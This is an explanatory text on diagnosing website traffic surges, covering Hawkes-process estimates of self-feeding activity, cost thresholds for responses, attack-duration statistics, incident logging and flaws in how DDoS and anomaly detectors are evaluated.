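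Signatures would help most when a fault causes the surge. If the library's phone app had signed its requests on the Tuesday of the surge, the staff could have seen at 10:05 that the extra traffic came from their own software and looked there for the cause. They would still have had to find out whether the app was passing on new requests from readers or repeating old ones.

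## Testing whether a surge is feeding itself

The surge in the library's catalogue traffic that Tuesday came from the phone app repeating its requests, not from an attack. Checks on the senders would have found genuine readers on familiar networks, asking for real books. To diagnose a surge like this, staff have to find out whether it is a response to something outside the system, such as a broadcast, or to the system's own earlier activity.

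### Generations of triggered actions

The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further actions that one action directly triggers. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections and call it a reproduction number. Suppose 1,000 people hear about the flood photographs on the radio and open the page, and every ten visits lead to six more because visitors send the link to friends. Then n is 0.6. The 1,000 outside visits trigger 600 more, which trigger 360, then 216, and so on. Counting itself, each outside visit leads on average to

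1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

visits, so

total activity = outside input / (1 − n)

At n = 0.6, 1,000 outside visits lead to a total of 2,500 visits. At n = 0.95 they lead to 20,000, and at 0.96 to 25,000. At n = 1 each generation is on average as large as the last, and above 1 it is larger. The total then has no limit until something runs out, such as people who haven't seen the page or the server's capacity to respond.

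The usual model of such activity is the Hawkes process, or self-exciting process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Researchers have used it for earthquakes and their aftershocks, for price changes and, in *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026), for seizures. It gives the rate of activity expected at time t:

λ(t) = μ + n · Σ h(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate of outside input, and the sum runs over all earlier actions, at times tᵢ. The function h describes the delay between an action and the ones it triggers. If n is zero, only the outside input remains, and actions arrive independently.

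Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, works out how the average rate develops from a standing start when the delays follow an exponential distribution. As multiples of the outside rate, his formula gives:

| n | After 5 average delays | After 50 average delays | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 5.2 | 18 | 20 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 51 | no ceiling |
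| 1.05 | 7.0 | 236 | no ceiling |

After five delays, activity with n = 1.05 is only about a third higher than with n = 0.95, even though only activity with n = 0.95 eventually levels off.

Once activity has levelled off, n equals the share of actions that earlier actions triggered. During growth that share is lower than n, because the latest actions haven't yet had time to trigger others. Rearranging Sornette's equation gives the correction:

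n = triggered share + growth rate × average delay

At 10:20 on the Tuesday, 5,400 of the library's 6,000 requests a minute were repeats, a share of 0.9, and traffic was growing at 0.115 a minute. If the app waits 30 seconds on average before repeating a request, n is about 0.96, and traffic would level off at around 14,000 requests a minute if n stayed there. If the app waits two minutes, n is 1.13 and traffic has no ceiling. An operator can't detect an n above 1 from the share of repeats alone, because a share can't exceed 1.

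### Half a million bursts on YouTube

Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function of a social system*, looked for the difference between outside-driven and self-feeding bursts in the view counts of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. They combined the Hawkes process with a heavy-tailed delay between hearing about a video and watching it, whose probability falls as 1/t^(1+θ), with θ between 0 and 1. The model predicts how quickly views fall after a peak:

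| Start of the burst | Spreading between viewers | Views after t days fall as | Exponent if θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock | Weak (n well below 1) | 1/t^(1+θ) | 1.4 |
| Outside shock | Strong (n near 1) | 1/t^(1−θ) | 0.6 |
| Inner growth | Strong | 1/t^(1−2θ) | 0.2 |
| Inner growth | Weak | no clear burst | none |

Ten days after the peak, a video in the first row gets about 4% of the views it got on the first day after the peak. The figures for the next two rows are 25% and 63%.

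About 90% of the videos had little activity or varied at random. The other 10%, about 500,000, had bursts. Crane and Sornette sorted these by the share of all views that fell on the busiest day. That share was at least 80% for the group they matched to weak spreading after an outside shock, 20% to 80% for strong spreading after a shock, and at most 20% for inner growth. The most common exponents in the three groups were 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2. A single value of θ fits all three, which is good evidence for the model.

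The evidence is weaker for any single video. Mitchell and Cates (2009), in *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions*, simulated bursts that began with an outside shock. The two types of decay appeared as predicted, and a suitable cut-off on the busiest day's share of views classified every simulated burst correctly. But the YouTube exponents varied far more than the model's randomness could explain, and some implied values of θ that the model doesn't allow. The half-million bursts therefore fit the model as groups, but many probably don't follow it individually.

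A burst's decay comes too late to trigger an alarm. Nobody can calculate the busiest day's share of the total until the burst is nearly over, and the library's traffic was still rising at 10:20. The first part of the decay can also mislead. In Mitchell and Cates's simulations, bursts with weak spreading at first fell as slowly as those with strong spreading, so fitting the whole decay gave an exponent of about 1.0 instead of 1.4.

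### The build-up before the peak

An operator can see the build-up over time. Crane and Sornette found much more growth before the peak in the group of surges that grew from within than in the two groups set off by outside shocks. In their Google search examples, searches for "tsunami" jumped suddenly after the Asian tsunami of December 2004, while searches for "Harry Potter movie" climbed before a film's release and fell almost symmetrically afterward.

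*Self-Organization on Social Media* found that self-feeding bursts on Twitter were larger when mentions of the keyword had fluctuated more beforehand. Bursts driven by outside events showed no such relationship. Larger fluctuations in mentions may therefore be an early sign that a topic is ready to spread.

A surge that builds gradually may be feeding itself, but the gradual build-up doesn't prove it. The film's trailers and advertising could have produced much of the Harry Potter climb, and an attacker can switch on machines in growing batches. A sudden jump is better evidence of an outside cause, provided the operator counts traffic over intervals shorter than the typical delay between an action and the ones it triggers. Automatic retries that follow one another within seconds can go through dozens of rounds in a few minutes, and in hourly counts that growth looks like a sudden jump.

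### Fitting counts or following links

The simplest estimate of n needs only the mean and variance of past counts. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, propose

n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

Independent arrivals have a variance equal to their mean, so the formula gives zero. It attributes any extra variance to triggering.

The library's traffic is an example of how this estimate can mislead. Its one-second counts average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, which gives n = 0.21. Its one-minute counts average 600 with a standard deviation of about 130, which gives 0.81. With the Hurst parameter at 0.85, hourly counts would give 0.95. The estimate keeps rising towards 1 as the interval grows, yet a few very long downloads could produce the same burstiness without any request triggering another.

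A more careful method uses the exact time of each action. It estimates the probability that each action came from outside, which is μ/λ, and divides the remaining probability among earlier actions according to how well the delays fit. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of actions each earlier one triggered, and repeating the calculation refines the estimate. Researchers often assume that n is below 1 when they fit Hawkes models, whatever data they use. *Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process* (2025), which covers activity recorded only at intervals, does so to keep the model stable. An alarm built on this assumption could never show an n of 1 or more.

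The other approach is to follow recorded links. If the library's app attached the original request's number to each repeat, the staff could count the repeats and divide by the number of requests old enough to have been repeated. Replies to messages, including messages between AI agents, carry similar links. With links, there is no need to guess the outside input, but gaps in the records lower the estimate. If a log captures 73% of the links, a true n of 1.2 will look like 0.88, and a runaway will seem to be under control. Links can also exaggerate influence, since someone who follows a friend's link might have visited anyway.

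Sornette compared the two approaches on the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea. He estimated n by fitting the dates on which 135 patients fell ill, and contact tracers had recorded who infected 73% of the 134 patients after the first. For patients who fell ill between 17 and 27 May, the fit gave 3.9 and the recorded links gave at least 2.5. For later patients, the fit gave 0.05, which was too low, since the links gave at least 0.10. Both methods put n above 1 in the first period and below 1 in the second.

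Neither result was available early. The fit needed data up to 1 June to establish that n had been above 1, and new cases peaked that day. n fell below 1 for patients who became ill from 28 May, but confirming this took data up to 11 June. People infected by a patient typically fell ill about 12.6 days after the patient did, and no method can measure n before those cases appear. Web operators face the same delay on a shorter scale. If an app repeats requests after 30 seconds, the operator can measure n within a minute or two, but if the surge spreads by word of mouth, it may take days.

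### When a changing input looks like self-feeding

The main objection to estimating n from counts comes from a dispute about financial markets. Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted a Hawkes process to price changes in futures on the S&P 500 share index and estimated that outside information drove about 70% of the changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007. Hardiman, Bouchaud and a colleague then claimed that n had been close to 1 throughout.

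Filimonov and Sornette tested that claim on artificial data in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013). For each trading day, they generated independent random events at that day's actual average rate. No event triggered another, so the true n was zero, but the fitted n stayed close to 1 for almost the whole period from 1998 to 2012. In another simulation, n was 0.5 throughout, but the rate of outside events differed between the two halves. The fitted n was 0.9 when the difference was 40% and 1 when it was 60%. The standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject these fits.

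The error occurs because the model assumes a constant outside rate, so it can attribute a busy period only to triggering. Filimonov and Sornette give the example of 18 September 2007, when the US Federal Reserve set its interest rate at 4.75%. Investors had expected 5%, and trading spiked at once. Subtracting the average daily pattern, as a traffic monitor subtracts its baseline, leaves most of that spike in the data, and the fitted model treats it as self-excitation. A radio mention of the library would have the same effect.

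Hardiman and Bouchaud replied that n = 1 was the best description within the Hawkes model, but that they doubted the model describes markets exactly. Their variance formula avoids errors from choosing the wrong delay distribution, and it again gave values approaching 1 as the interval lengthened. But the formula also counts slow changes in the outside rate as triggering, so it can't settle the dispute. They also showed that the rise in n since 1998 disappears if the counting interval halves every 18 months to match faster trading. The rise may therefore reflect traders reacting more quickly rather than more often.

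Later studies allowed the outside rate to vary. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette's *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (2019) attributes much of the apparent memory in such data to untreated trends, shocks and shifts. Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley's *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates* (2020) found that, after controlling for these changes, n was usually far from 1 and depended little on the length of the data. Sornette was on one side of the original dispute, so these studies are not independent confirmation.

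His 2026 paper adds that a real but temporary runaway can also produce an estimate near 1. In simulations where n was 0.65 except for a period at 1.35 lasting eight average delays, fitting a constant n typically gave 0.96. An operator would conclude from this that the system was always close to running away, when it had run away once and recovered.

Sornette's remedy is to fit several models, including one in which n changes temporarily and one in which the outside input does, and keep the one that fits best. This method caught 71% of simulated runaways and mistook a fivefold rise in outside input for a runaway 0.5% of the time. A competing method that smoothed both quantities caught 94% in one setting but misclassified 34% of the outside surges.

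These results depend on knowing the delay. Sornette tested a version that considered only changes in n, and its false alarm rate rose from 4% to 34% when it assumed delays twice as long as the true ones. If the outside input changes as quickly as actions trigger one another, the operator can't separate the two causes from counts alone and needs links or outside evidence, such as a news report.

More data doesn't always help either. *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (2026) shows that when n is close to 1 and delays are heavy-tailed, an analyst can reliably estimate the outside rate but not how far n is from 1. The ceiling depends on that distance, and is 20 times the outside input at n = 0.95 and 100 times at n = 0.99.

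### Self-feeding crowds

A high n doesn't mean that a surge is harmful. Ordinary word of mouth has a high n, and publishers hope for it. Crane and Sornette called self-feeding videos "viral" and those that spread weakly "junk", and the viral videos averaged about 33,700 views each, compared with 16,500 for the junk ones. If the 2012 estimate for the S&P futures is right, most price changes on an ordinary trading day are responses to earlier ones. A crowd that grows because people send each other a link is still a flash event, since each visitor wants the page.

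A low n doesn't rule out an attack either. When hijacked computers send two searches a minute on a schedule, the searches don't trigger more searches, so n is zero and all the traffic counts as outside input. A worm such as Code Red, by contrast, spreads only while n is above 1, meaning that each infected server infects more than one other on average.

The operator has to judge a self-feeding surge by what the triggered actions accomplish. Suppose earlier requests triggered nine in ten of the library's 6,000 requests a minute. If friends are sharing the link to the flood photographs, the number of separate readers rises with the requests, but if the app is repeating its own requests, that number stays where it was at ten o'clock.

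## Choosing a response while the cause is uncertain

An operator may have to respond to a surge before knowing its cause. Suppose the library's first test flags a surge, which leaves a 32% chance that it is an attack. The staff could do nothing, make everybody queue, or block the suspicious senders. The best choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### When acting pays

Let p be the probability that the surge is pathological. C_false is the cost of responding to what turns out to be a crowd, mostly harm to real visitors. C_miss is the cost of letting a pathological surge through. Responding is cheaper on average when

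p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose an attack that gets through would cost the library £500, while blocking a genuine crowd would cost £2,000 because it would turn readers away. Blocking is then worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is above 2,000/2,500, or 80%. A waiting room, a page that holds visitors until the server has space, costs about £100 if the surge is a crowd, so it is worthwhile above 1/6, or about 17%. At 32%, the staff should open the waiting room and not block anyone. The costs are guesses, but they would have to be far off to justify blocking. At 32%, a block would be worthwhile only if blocking a crowd cost less than about £240.

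The formula assumes that the response removes the whole loss. A waiting room rarely does, because attackers wait in the same line. Suppose the library's server can answer 2,000 requests a minute and 6,000 arrive, 600 of them from readers. If the waiting room admits requests at random, a third of the readers' requests get through, so it prevents about a third of the loss. For a response that prevents only a share e of the loss, the threshold is

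C_false / (C_false + e × C_miss)

With e at one third, the waiting room is justified as a defence against an attack only if the probability of an attack is at least 37.5%, so 32% is no longer enough. It may still be justified by the 68% chance that the surge is something else. If the surge is a crowd big enough to bring the server down, a waiting room helps the crowd too. C_false is then negative, and the staff should open the waiting room however unlikely an attack is.

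These thresholds compare each response with doing nothing. Once the waiting room is open, blocking prevents less additional loss, so the library would need to be about 85% sure of an attack before blocking.

### Checks after an alarm

It makes sense to start with checks that take a minute and could identify the cause, before moving on to those that require searching the logs.

| Check | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
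|---|---|---|
| Measurement fault | Whether there was a surge at all | The cause, if there was one |
| Calendar | Whether the site expected a crowd, and how large | Whether an attacker chose the same hour |
| News and comparable sites | Whether people have a reason to come | Whether the visitors are those people |
| Composition | Whether a few machines, or odd requests, make up the surge | Careful attackers, and crowds that arrive through AI assistants |
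| Self-feeding | Whether software is repeating its own requests | Whether the original requests are legitimate |
| Effect on the service | How soon the staff must act | The cause |

Staff should monitor the effect on the service from the start, because it determines how long the other checks can take. To check for a measurement fault, they can compare traffic counts from two places, such as the server and the content delivery network.

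A news story can attract attackers as well as readers. Cloudflare (2026) reports that media companies received 14.2% of the web requests it blocked as attacks in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the next-highest industry's share. It links this to coverage of Iran, Ukraine and the World Cup. Within 72 hours of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran that began on 28 February, security researchers recorded 149 claims of attacks by hacktivists.

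A matching news story is therefore weaker evidence of a real crowd when attackers follow the news closely. If 80% of the library's crowds and 20% of its attacks come with such a story, finding one lowers the chance of an attack from 32% to about 11%. The waiting room is then no longer worth using, even if it would prevent all the loss from an attack. If half of attacks come with a story, the chance falls only to 23%.

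The composition check can start by counting addresses. Wendell and Freedman (2011), in *Going Viral*, searched four years of logs from CoralCDN, a free network of about 300 servers that delivered copies of other sites' pages. They found 3,553 surges that rose like flash crowds, but 1,052 of these came from fewer than ten addresses each. Some of those they inspected by hand were attempts to guess passwords.

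They also used the referrer, a field in which a browser names the page whose link the visitor followed. In 123 of the remaining 2,501 crowds, more than a third of the requests came from links on the news-sharing site Digg. If most of the library's new visitors arrive from the radio station's page, the surge is probably a crowd, although a program can fake a referrer. The lack of a common referrer is little evidence against a crowd, because the eight sites that Wendell and Freedman list as frequent sources account for at most 196 of the crowds.

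When an attack uses many home connections, each sender looks ordinary. *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (Help Net Security, 2026), a summary of a report by the security company NETSCOUT, suggests looking for senders that act together, for example by changing their request rates at the same moment.

### Responses, from mild to severe

The mildest response is to serve stored copies of pages, or plainer versions that take less work to produce. Visitors lose some features, and the site may lose its visit statistics. Stored copies would help the library with a rush to the flood photographs, but not with catalogue searches. Wendell and Freedman warn that even plainer pages may not save an overloaded server. Attackers can also move to whatever the site hasn't stored. At Read the Docs, Fischer and his colleagues had Cloudflare answering the first flooded redirects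 directly within about half an hour, but the attackers moved on to other pages.

A queue delays visitors without refusing any until it is full. Telekom's *Our Content Management System (CMS) became an attack target* describes an attack that raised requests to ten times normal and filled the queue in front of its servers, which had a fixed limit of 1,024. If the library's server received 6,000 requests a minute and answered 2,000, a queue of that size would fill in about 15 seconds. If the queue is longer, people give up waiting, and the server then uses its capacity to answer visitors who have left.

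Slowing means limiting how many requests each sender, or all senders together, can make. A limit per address penalises people who share one and barely affects a large botnet. A limit on the total protects the server but doesn't distinguish readers from attackers. Senders also tend to retry refused requests. This matters most in runaway activity like the library's, where a phone app repeats each refused request, so the limit adds traffic. Making the app wait longer before each retry works better there.

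Challenges require visitors to prove that a person or an ordinary browser is present. They delay people by only a few seconds, as readers of Google News found in 2009, but they shut out legitimate programs, which is why Read the Docs used them selectively. When someone on Hacker News asked about this, Fischer replied that the attack never forced a choice between challenging everyone and a complete outage. In the formula, C_false was high and C_miss was below that of a complete outage.

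Blocking, which refuses some senders altogether, works best when the attack comes from few addresses or from networks that real visitors don't use. Help Net Security calls blocking by address unreliable because home IP addresses change and attackers who route traffic through other people's connections switch between them often. Blocking whole networks also shuts out the customers who share them. Sometimes the operator learns too late that a block could have worked. The hosting company TornadoVPS's *July 2026 DDoS Retrospective* (2026) puts the number of attacking addresses in the low thousands, few enough that listing and blocking them might have been feasible.

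The most severe response is to close the service, as AXS did when it stopped the Garth Brooks sale. This makes sense when bots are trying to buy the tickets, because the seats remain available for a later sale, but if the attacker only wants the site offline, closing it achieves that.

### An automatic limit on total requests

Chen and Heidemann's *Flash Crowd Mitigation via Adaptive Admission Control based on Application-level Observations* describes the network early warning system (NEWS), a router program from the early 2000s that limits total requests without human help. NEWS measures how fast responses travel to the visitors with the fastest connections, since these responses slow down most when the server or its link is overloaded. It raises an alarm when their speed falls and the request rate rises, each by more than a set margin such as 10%. It then caps the number of requests it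 admits, and raises or lowers the cap depending on which direction has worked better so far.

In the first tests, which were all simulated, NEWS checked for trouble every four minutes and detected a crowd about ten minutes after it arrived. It held back 56% of requests, which cut the share of response packets lost in the network from 17% to 1%. Admitted requests got responses twice as fast. A hand-tuned fixed limit did slightly better, but an operator would have to find the right limit for each site.

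The 56% figure probably overstates how many visitors NEWS turned away. The server admitted 3.6 requests a second with NEWS and 4 without it. If NEWS held back 56%, about eight requests a second must have been arriving, and roughly half of those were presumably repeats of refused requests.

In a 2005 version, Chen and Heidemann replayed logs from the 1998 World Cup site, with NEWS checking every 60 seconds. NEWS detected the crowd within 20 seconds, discarded 32% of requests and cut packet loss from 25% to 2%. In a trial on real machines, NEWS took 88 seconds to detect the crowd. When it checked every 15 or 30 seconds, it raised a false alarm before the crowd arrived.

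These figures are mainly of historical interest, since the link in the machine trial carried only two megabits a second. Monitoring response speed as well as the number of requests remains more relevant. Chen and Heidemann tested NEWS on crowds, not attacks. In a flood, it would protect the server but admit mostly attackers, as the library's waiting room would.

### How fast crowds rise

The natural response to a crowd is to add capacity, if it can arrive in time. Wendell and Freedman simulated this for their 2,501 crowds. Each simulated service began with enough machines for 5% of the crowd's peak and added more every ten seconds as traffic grew. When new machines took ten minutes to start, 66% of the crowds overloaded the service at least briefly, even though the target was to keep machines only 10% busy. Most crowds required machines that could start in less than a minute. When Wendell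 and Freedman timed Amazon's cloud on 31 August 2011, most machines took one to two minutes to start.

Their definition covered only steep surges, in which requests at least doubled in each of several successive intervals of one minute to an hour and peaked at more than 15 times the site's average. Some of the sharpest rises occurred because sites such as the *Boston Herald* sent visitors to CoralCDN only when their own servers were overloaded. Ordinary crowds may leave more time to respond, and machines may start faster now.

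An operator can do the same calculation for a particular site. The library's surge doubled every six minutes. If extra capacity took ten minutes to start, staff who ordered it when the alarm went off at 10:05 would get it at 10:15. By then, traffic had risen from 1,070 to 3,370 requests a minute, so they would have to order enough capacity for more than three times the load they saw at 10:05.

### How long attacks last

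Cloudflare, DigiCert, Fastly and NETSCOUT sell protection against attacks and publish how long the attacks on their networks last. The Cloudflare (2026) figures are from its report on July to September, and the NETSCOUT figures are from a report summarised by Help Net Security. Network-layer attacks flood connections and equipment, while web floods send requests for pages.

| Source and period | Attacks | Duration |
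|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July–September 2026 | Network-layer | 96% under ten minutes |
| Cloudflare, July–September 2025 | Network-layer | 89% under ten minutes |
| Cloudflare, July–September 2025 | Web floods | 71% under ten minutes |
| DigiCert, 2025 | All | Median 7.6 minutes, average 28.7 |
| Fastly, a June report | All | Nearly half under one minute |
| Help Net Security, January–June 2026 | All | 3.1% one minute or less |

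The last two rows differ more than tenfold on very short attacks. The companies have different customers and may also define attacks differently. DigiCert's monthly average fell by 80% between 2024 and 2025, from 12,501 attacks to 2,499. The company says this is partly because it retuned its alerts to allow for traffic growth and flash crowds, so some of the earlier "attacks" were probably crowds.

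The figure for web floods is the most relevant to a website like the library's, and nearly three in ten of those floods lasted longer than ten minutes. The attacks that operators describe themselves are often longer, like the ten-day one at Read the Docs, but people don't usually write about attacks they barely noticed.

Cloudflare, which sells automatic, always-on protection, concludes that such protection is necessary because people cannot react in time. Its figures show that most attacks end before anyone could work through the checks. But a few long attacks account for most of the time that sites spend under attack. The attacks in DigiCert's data lasted 28.7 minutes on average, so at most 35% of the total attack time can fall within the first ten minutes of an attack. Staff who start acting after ten minutes will miss most attacks, but they can still act during at least 65% of the total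 attack time.

A site can automate the mild responses, which start at low thresholds and are easy to undo, and leave blocking and closure to people. Automatic defences still need supervision. In June 2024, Cloudflare's new rule against denial-of-service attacks caused errors and delays for its own customers. Staff should also keep a mild response running for a while after traffic falls, because timeouts and repeated packets can disrupt a service for hours after a short attack.

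### What to record

A site has to decide before a surge what it will save, or it could end up like the FCC, which had no analysis to show investigators.

The most important record to keep is the web server's request log, which should include the referrer and any requests that the site refused. If a filter discards traffic without recording it, the site loses the evidence needed to check whether the filter was right. If there are too many requests to log, the site can log a random sample, such as one in a hundred, and record the sampling rate.

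The log should cover the whole site, because a flood can hide another attack. ITPro's *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* describes a case from the security company Link11 in which attackers flooded two domains while probing for a way in. The defenders noticed the probing only because it came from some of the same addresses as the flood.

The staff should also write down when they opened the waiting room, changed a limit or blocked a network. Otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether traffic fell because the attack ended or because a filter removed it. It helps to record the probability they assigned to an attack at the time and their reasons, and to save any news story or post that might have sent visitors, along with the time it appeared.

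These records belong somewhere that will still work if the site goes down. TornadoVPS had expected an attack and logged in to its monitoring system beforehand, but not to its X account. That login required a code sent by email, which couldn't arrive while the network was down. The company also reported the attack to the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and says the agencies helped confirm the type of attack.

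A site may need its records again soon. Link11 reports that 56% of the organisations attacked in the first half of 2026 were attacked again within 30 days, up from 46% a year earlier.

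## Testing a detector before trusting it

A site with good records of past surges can test a detector on them before relying on it. Many buyers instead start from published accuracy figures, which are nearly always excellent. In their survey *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI*, Apostu, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often report 99% detection for their models, while denial-of-service attacks remain very effective in practice. They think the near-perfect scores most probably come from the data, much of which was generated in laboratories.

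### A crowd from one place, an attack from another

A program needs examples of both crowds and attacks to learn the difference, and public recordings of crowds are scarce. Researchers have therefore often used a log from the 1998 World Cup site for the crowd and a 2007 recording published by CAIDA, a US centre for internet measurement, for the attack. Bhatia and colleagues used this pair for their 2011 comparison. The attack recording contains 66 minutes of pings sent to one machine, while the crowd log covers 92 days of page requests to 33 servers.

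A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, could get a perfect score on this pair of recordings by checking whether each record is a ping. It would have learned to tell the two recordings apart, and it would mistake a flood of page requests for a crowd.

*An Efficient Multilevel Probabilistic Model for Abnormal Traffic Detection* compares one hour of the World Cup log with one minute of the CAIDA attack. It notes that the attack packets were almost all the same size, while the crowd's varied. But pings from one program tend to be the same size, and a web log normally records the size of the pages sent back, so the difference may have little to do with whether the traffic is hostile. The attack minute also contained 296,361 packets, about 70 times the crowd's average of 4,200 requests a minute, so volume alone would separate the two. That minute still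 had only about a twentieth of the recording's average traffic, so it probably came from the first 25 minutes, before the flood reached full strength.

Generating both kinds of traffic on one network removes part of the problem. In *Isolation of DDoS Attacks and Flash Events in Internet Traffic*, Mihanjo and Mongi (2022) imitated the traffic from the last 16 minutes of the Argentina–England match in the World Cup log and ran a scripted attack on the same laboratory network. The attack opened connections and never completed them. Unfinished connections are a sign of that kind of attack, but a detector that relies on them will miss a flood of complete requests.

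For *Pragmatic DDoS detection on AWS cloud with lightweight machine learning* (2025), Molnar and Sabodashko sent ordinary traffic, a legitimate surge and two attacks to the same test shop. A model trained only on ordinary traffic and an attack failed when the legitimate surge arrived. After they added a surge to the training data, two models raised no false alarms, and one of them also caught an attack it hadn't seen in training.

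However, the test was very short, with 125 harmless minutes, and it reused the training scenarios for everything except the new attack. Even if those minutes had all been new and independent, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.4%, or about 34 false alarms a day. Molnar and Sabodashko had also given the first attack few addresses and the crowd many, so the models could learn to tell them apart by the number of addresses, a difference that attackers of Read the Docs easily removed.

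Pooling several datasets doesn't solve the problem either. *Enhancing DDoS Detection*, by Nagy, Orosz and colleagues, describes the most cited study in the field since 2020. An early version of that study's detector did very well on the dataset it was trained on and poorly on another. Its designers then merged three datasets and kept a tenth of each for testing, so the final test again used traffic from the same places as the training traffic. Researchers still use such data. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (2026), for example, uses a 2019 collection whose harmless traffic imitates 25 users.

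### Tanchun's borrowed background

Li and colleagues, who built the detector Tanchun, ran into the same shortage in 2026. Their real attack recordings came from a scrubber, a device that filters attack traffic and keeps only what it flags as anomalous. They had no ordinary traffic from the same networks, so they used traffic from the Japanese archive and, for their final trial, from a campus web server.

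The Tanchun evaluation reduced the problem in several ways. It always trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic. In one test, four attacks and the background all came from the same laboratory network, and Tanchun had to recognise attacks it hadn't trained on. The final trial replayed campus traffic, which made the background realistic, but the attacks still came from elsewhere. For actual use, the paper recommends collecting ordinary traffic from the network to be protected and attack examples from defences such browser challenges, which removes the mismatch if those defences guard the same network. The discussion section doesn't mention the mismatch as a limitation of the published scores.

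A side experiment with Tanchun suggests that the source of the test traffic may matter. Removing the part of Tanchun that follows each client from second to second barely changed its score on a test that mixed Japanese background traffic with laboratory attacks, from 0.982 to 0.980. On a test where all the traffic came from one network, the same change lowered the score from 0.955 to 0.292. The second test was also harder because its attacks were new, but the mixed test still did little to reveal the reduced version's weakness.

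An operator can check for this by training the same classifier to tell one source's ordinary traffic from the other's. If it succeeds, it can identify the source of the traffic, so its score on attacks is suspect. The CAIDA recording doesn't allow this check because it contains no ordinary traffic.

### Why anomaly detectors stayed in the laboratory

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors for network security and operators used so few. They argued that intrusion detection is harder than product recommendation or spam filtering, where machine learning was already succeeding, for several reasons. Machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to what it has seen than at recognising something new. Mistakes are more serious, since a poor book recommendation does little harm but a false alarm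 takes up an analyst's time. An alarm that only reports something unusual leaves the operator to work out what it means. Ordinary traffic varies enormously, even within one network. Good test data is scarce, and attackers adapt to avoid detection.

Sommer and Paxson also retold an old story, possibly a legend, about a neural network trained to spot tanks in photographs. It had learned to recognise the weather instead, because the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days. They advised researchers to find out why a detector gets cases right as well as why it gets them wrong.

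Researchers have since made some progress on explaining alarms. *XION* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2026) learns how measurements of ordinary traffic depend on one another, then shows which of those relationships broke during an alarm and when, so the operator has somewhere to start looking. But the paper tests the method on standard public datasets and leaves out attackers who know the detector and adapt to it.

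Nagy and colleagues have published better data, collected in the same way from four commercial networks. It includes suspicious traffic that is neither clearly an attack nor clearly normal. A commercial detector labelled the traffic, with periodic manual checks, so a model trained on it partly learns to reproduce that detector's labels. The dataset also leaves out traffic to destinations that receive little data, so a flood of small searches could overwhelm the library's catalogue without appearing in such records.

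Anomaly detection is also now used in practice for some narrow tasks, as Sommer and Paxson recommended. Microsoft's detection agent, for example, examines only incidents already under investigation. False alarms are still as harmful as they were, and attacks are still as rare.

### Benchmarks for detectors that watch counts

Detectors that look only at counts avoid some of these problems, but the shared datasets researchers use to compare them, called benchmarks, have others. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh (2021) criticised the most popular ones in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress*. They solved about 86% of the series in a Yahoo collection with a single line of code, such as a limit on the change between two readings. They also found mislabelled data, including unlabelled stretches that looked the same as a labelled anomaly.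 In some series the anomaly tended to come near the end, so a detector could do well by always flagging the last readings.

Many papers then inflated their scores further with a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any reading within a labelled anomaly, the rule counts every reading in that anomaly as detected. Suppose the library has one attack lasting 100 minutes in a day of 1,440 one-minute counts, and a "detector" flags 5% of minutes at random. On average it produces these results:

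| | Without adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack minutes counted as detected | 5 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| False alarms | 67 | 67 |
| Precision | 7% | 60% |
| F1 score | 0.06 | 0.75 |

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Siwon Kim et al., 2022) showed that random scores could beat published detectors in this way.

Point adjustment is sensible in one respect, because staff need only one alarm per attack. But it counts one lucky flag as 100 successes while still counting false alarms one at a time. Counting alarms by episode would give one true alarm and up to 67 false ones, a precision as low as about 1.5%. Point adjustment also hides delay, since a detector that first flags an attack in its last minute scores the same as one that flags it in the first.

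Simple methods do well when tested with better data and measures. *The Elephant in the Room* (Qinghua Liu and John Paparrizos, 2024) describes TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 series selected from 40 datasets. Among the 40 detectors tested, statistical methods and simple neural networks often outperformed more elaborate ones. Neural networks were more promising on series that combine several measurements, and pretrained models were more promising on isolated spikes. *mTSBench* (2025) tested detectors on series with several measurements and found none that was best on every dataset. The library should therefore include the median of past weeks in any trial, and adopt a more complicated method only if it does better on the library's own traffic.

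### Precision at the site's own base rate

Vendors and researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

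The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on how common attacks are, which makes it a poor guide to daily use. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless cases has an area of about 0.995 if its scores follow bell curves of equal width. When half of the cases are attacks, its precision (the share of flagged cases that are attacks) is 98.9%. When one case in 1,000 is an attack, as in much live traffic, its precision falls to 8.3%, but the area is still 0.995.

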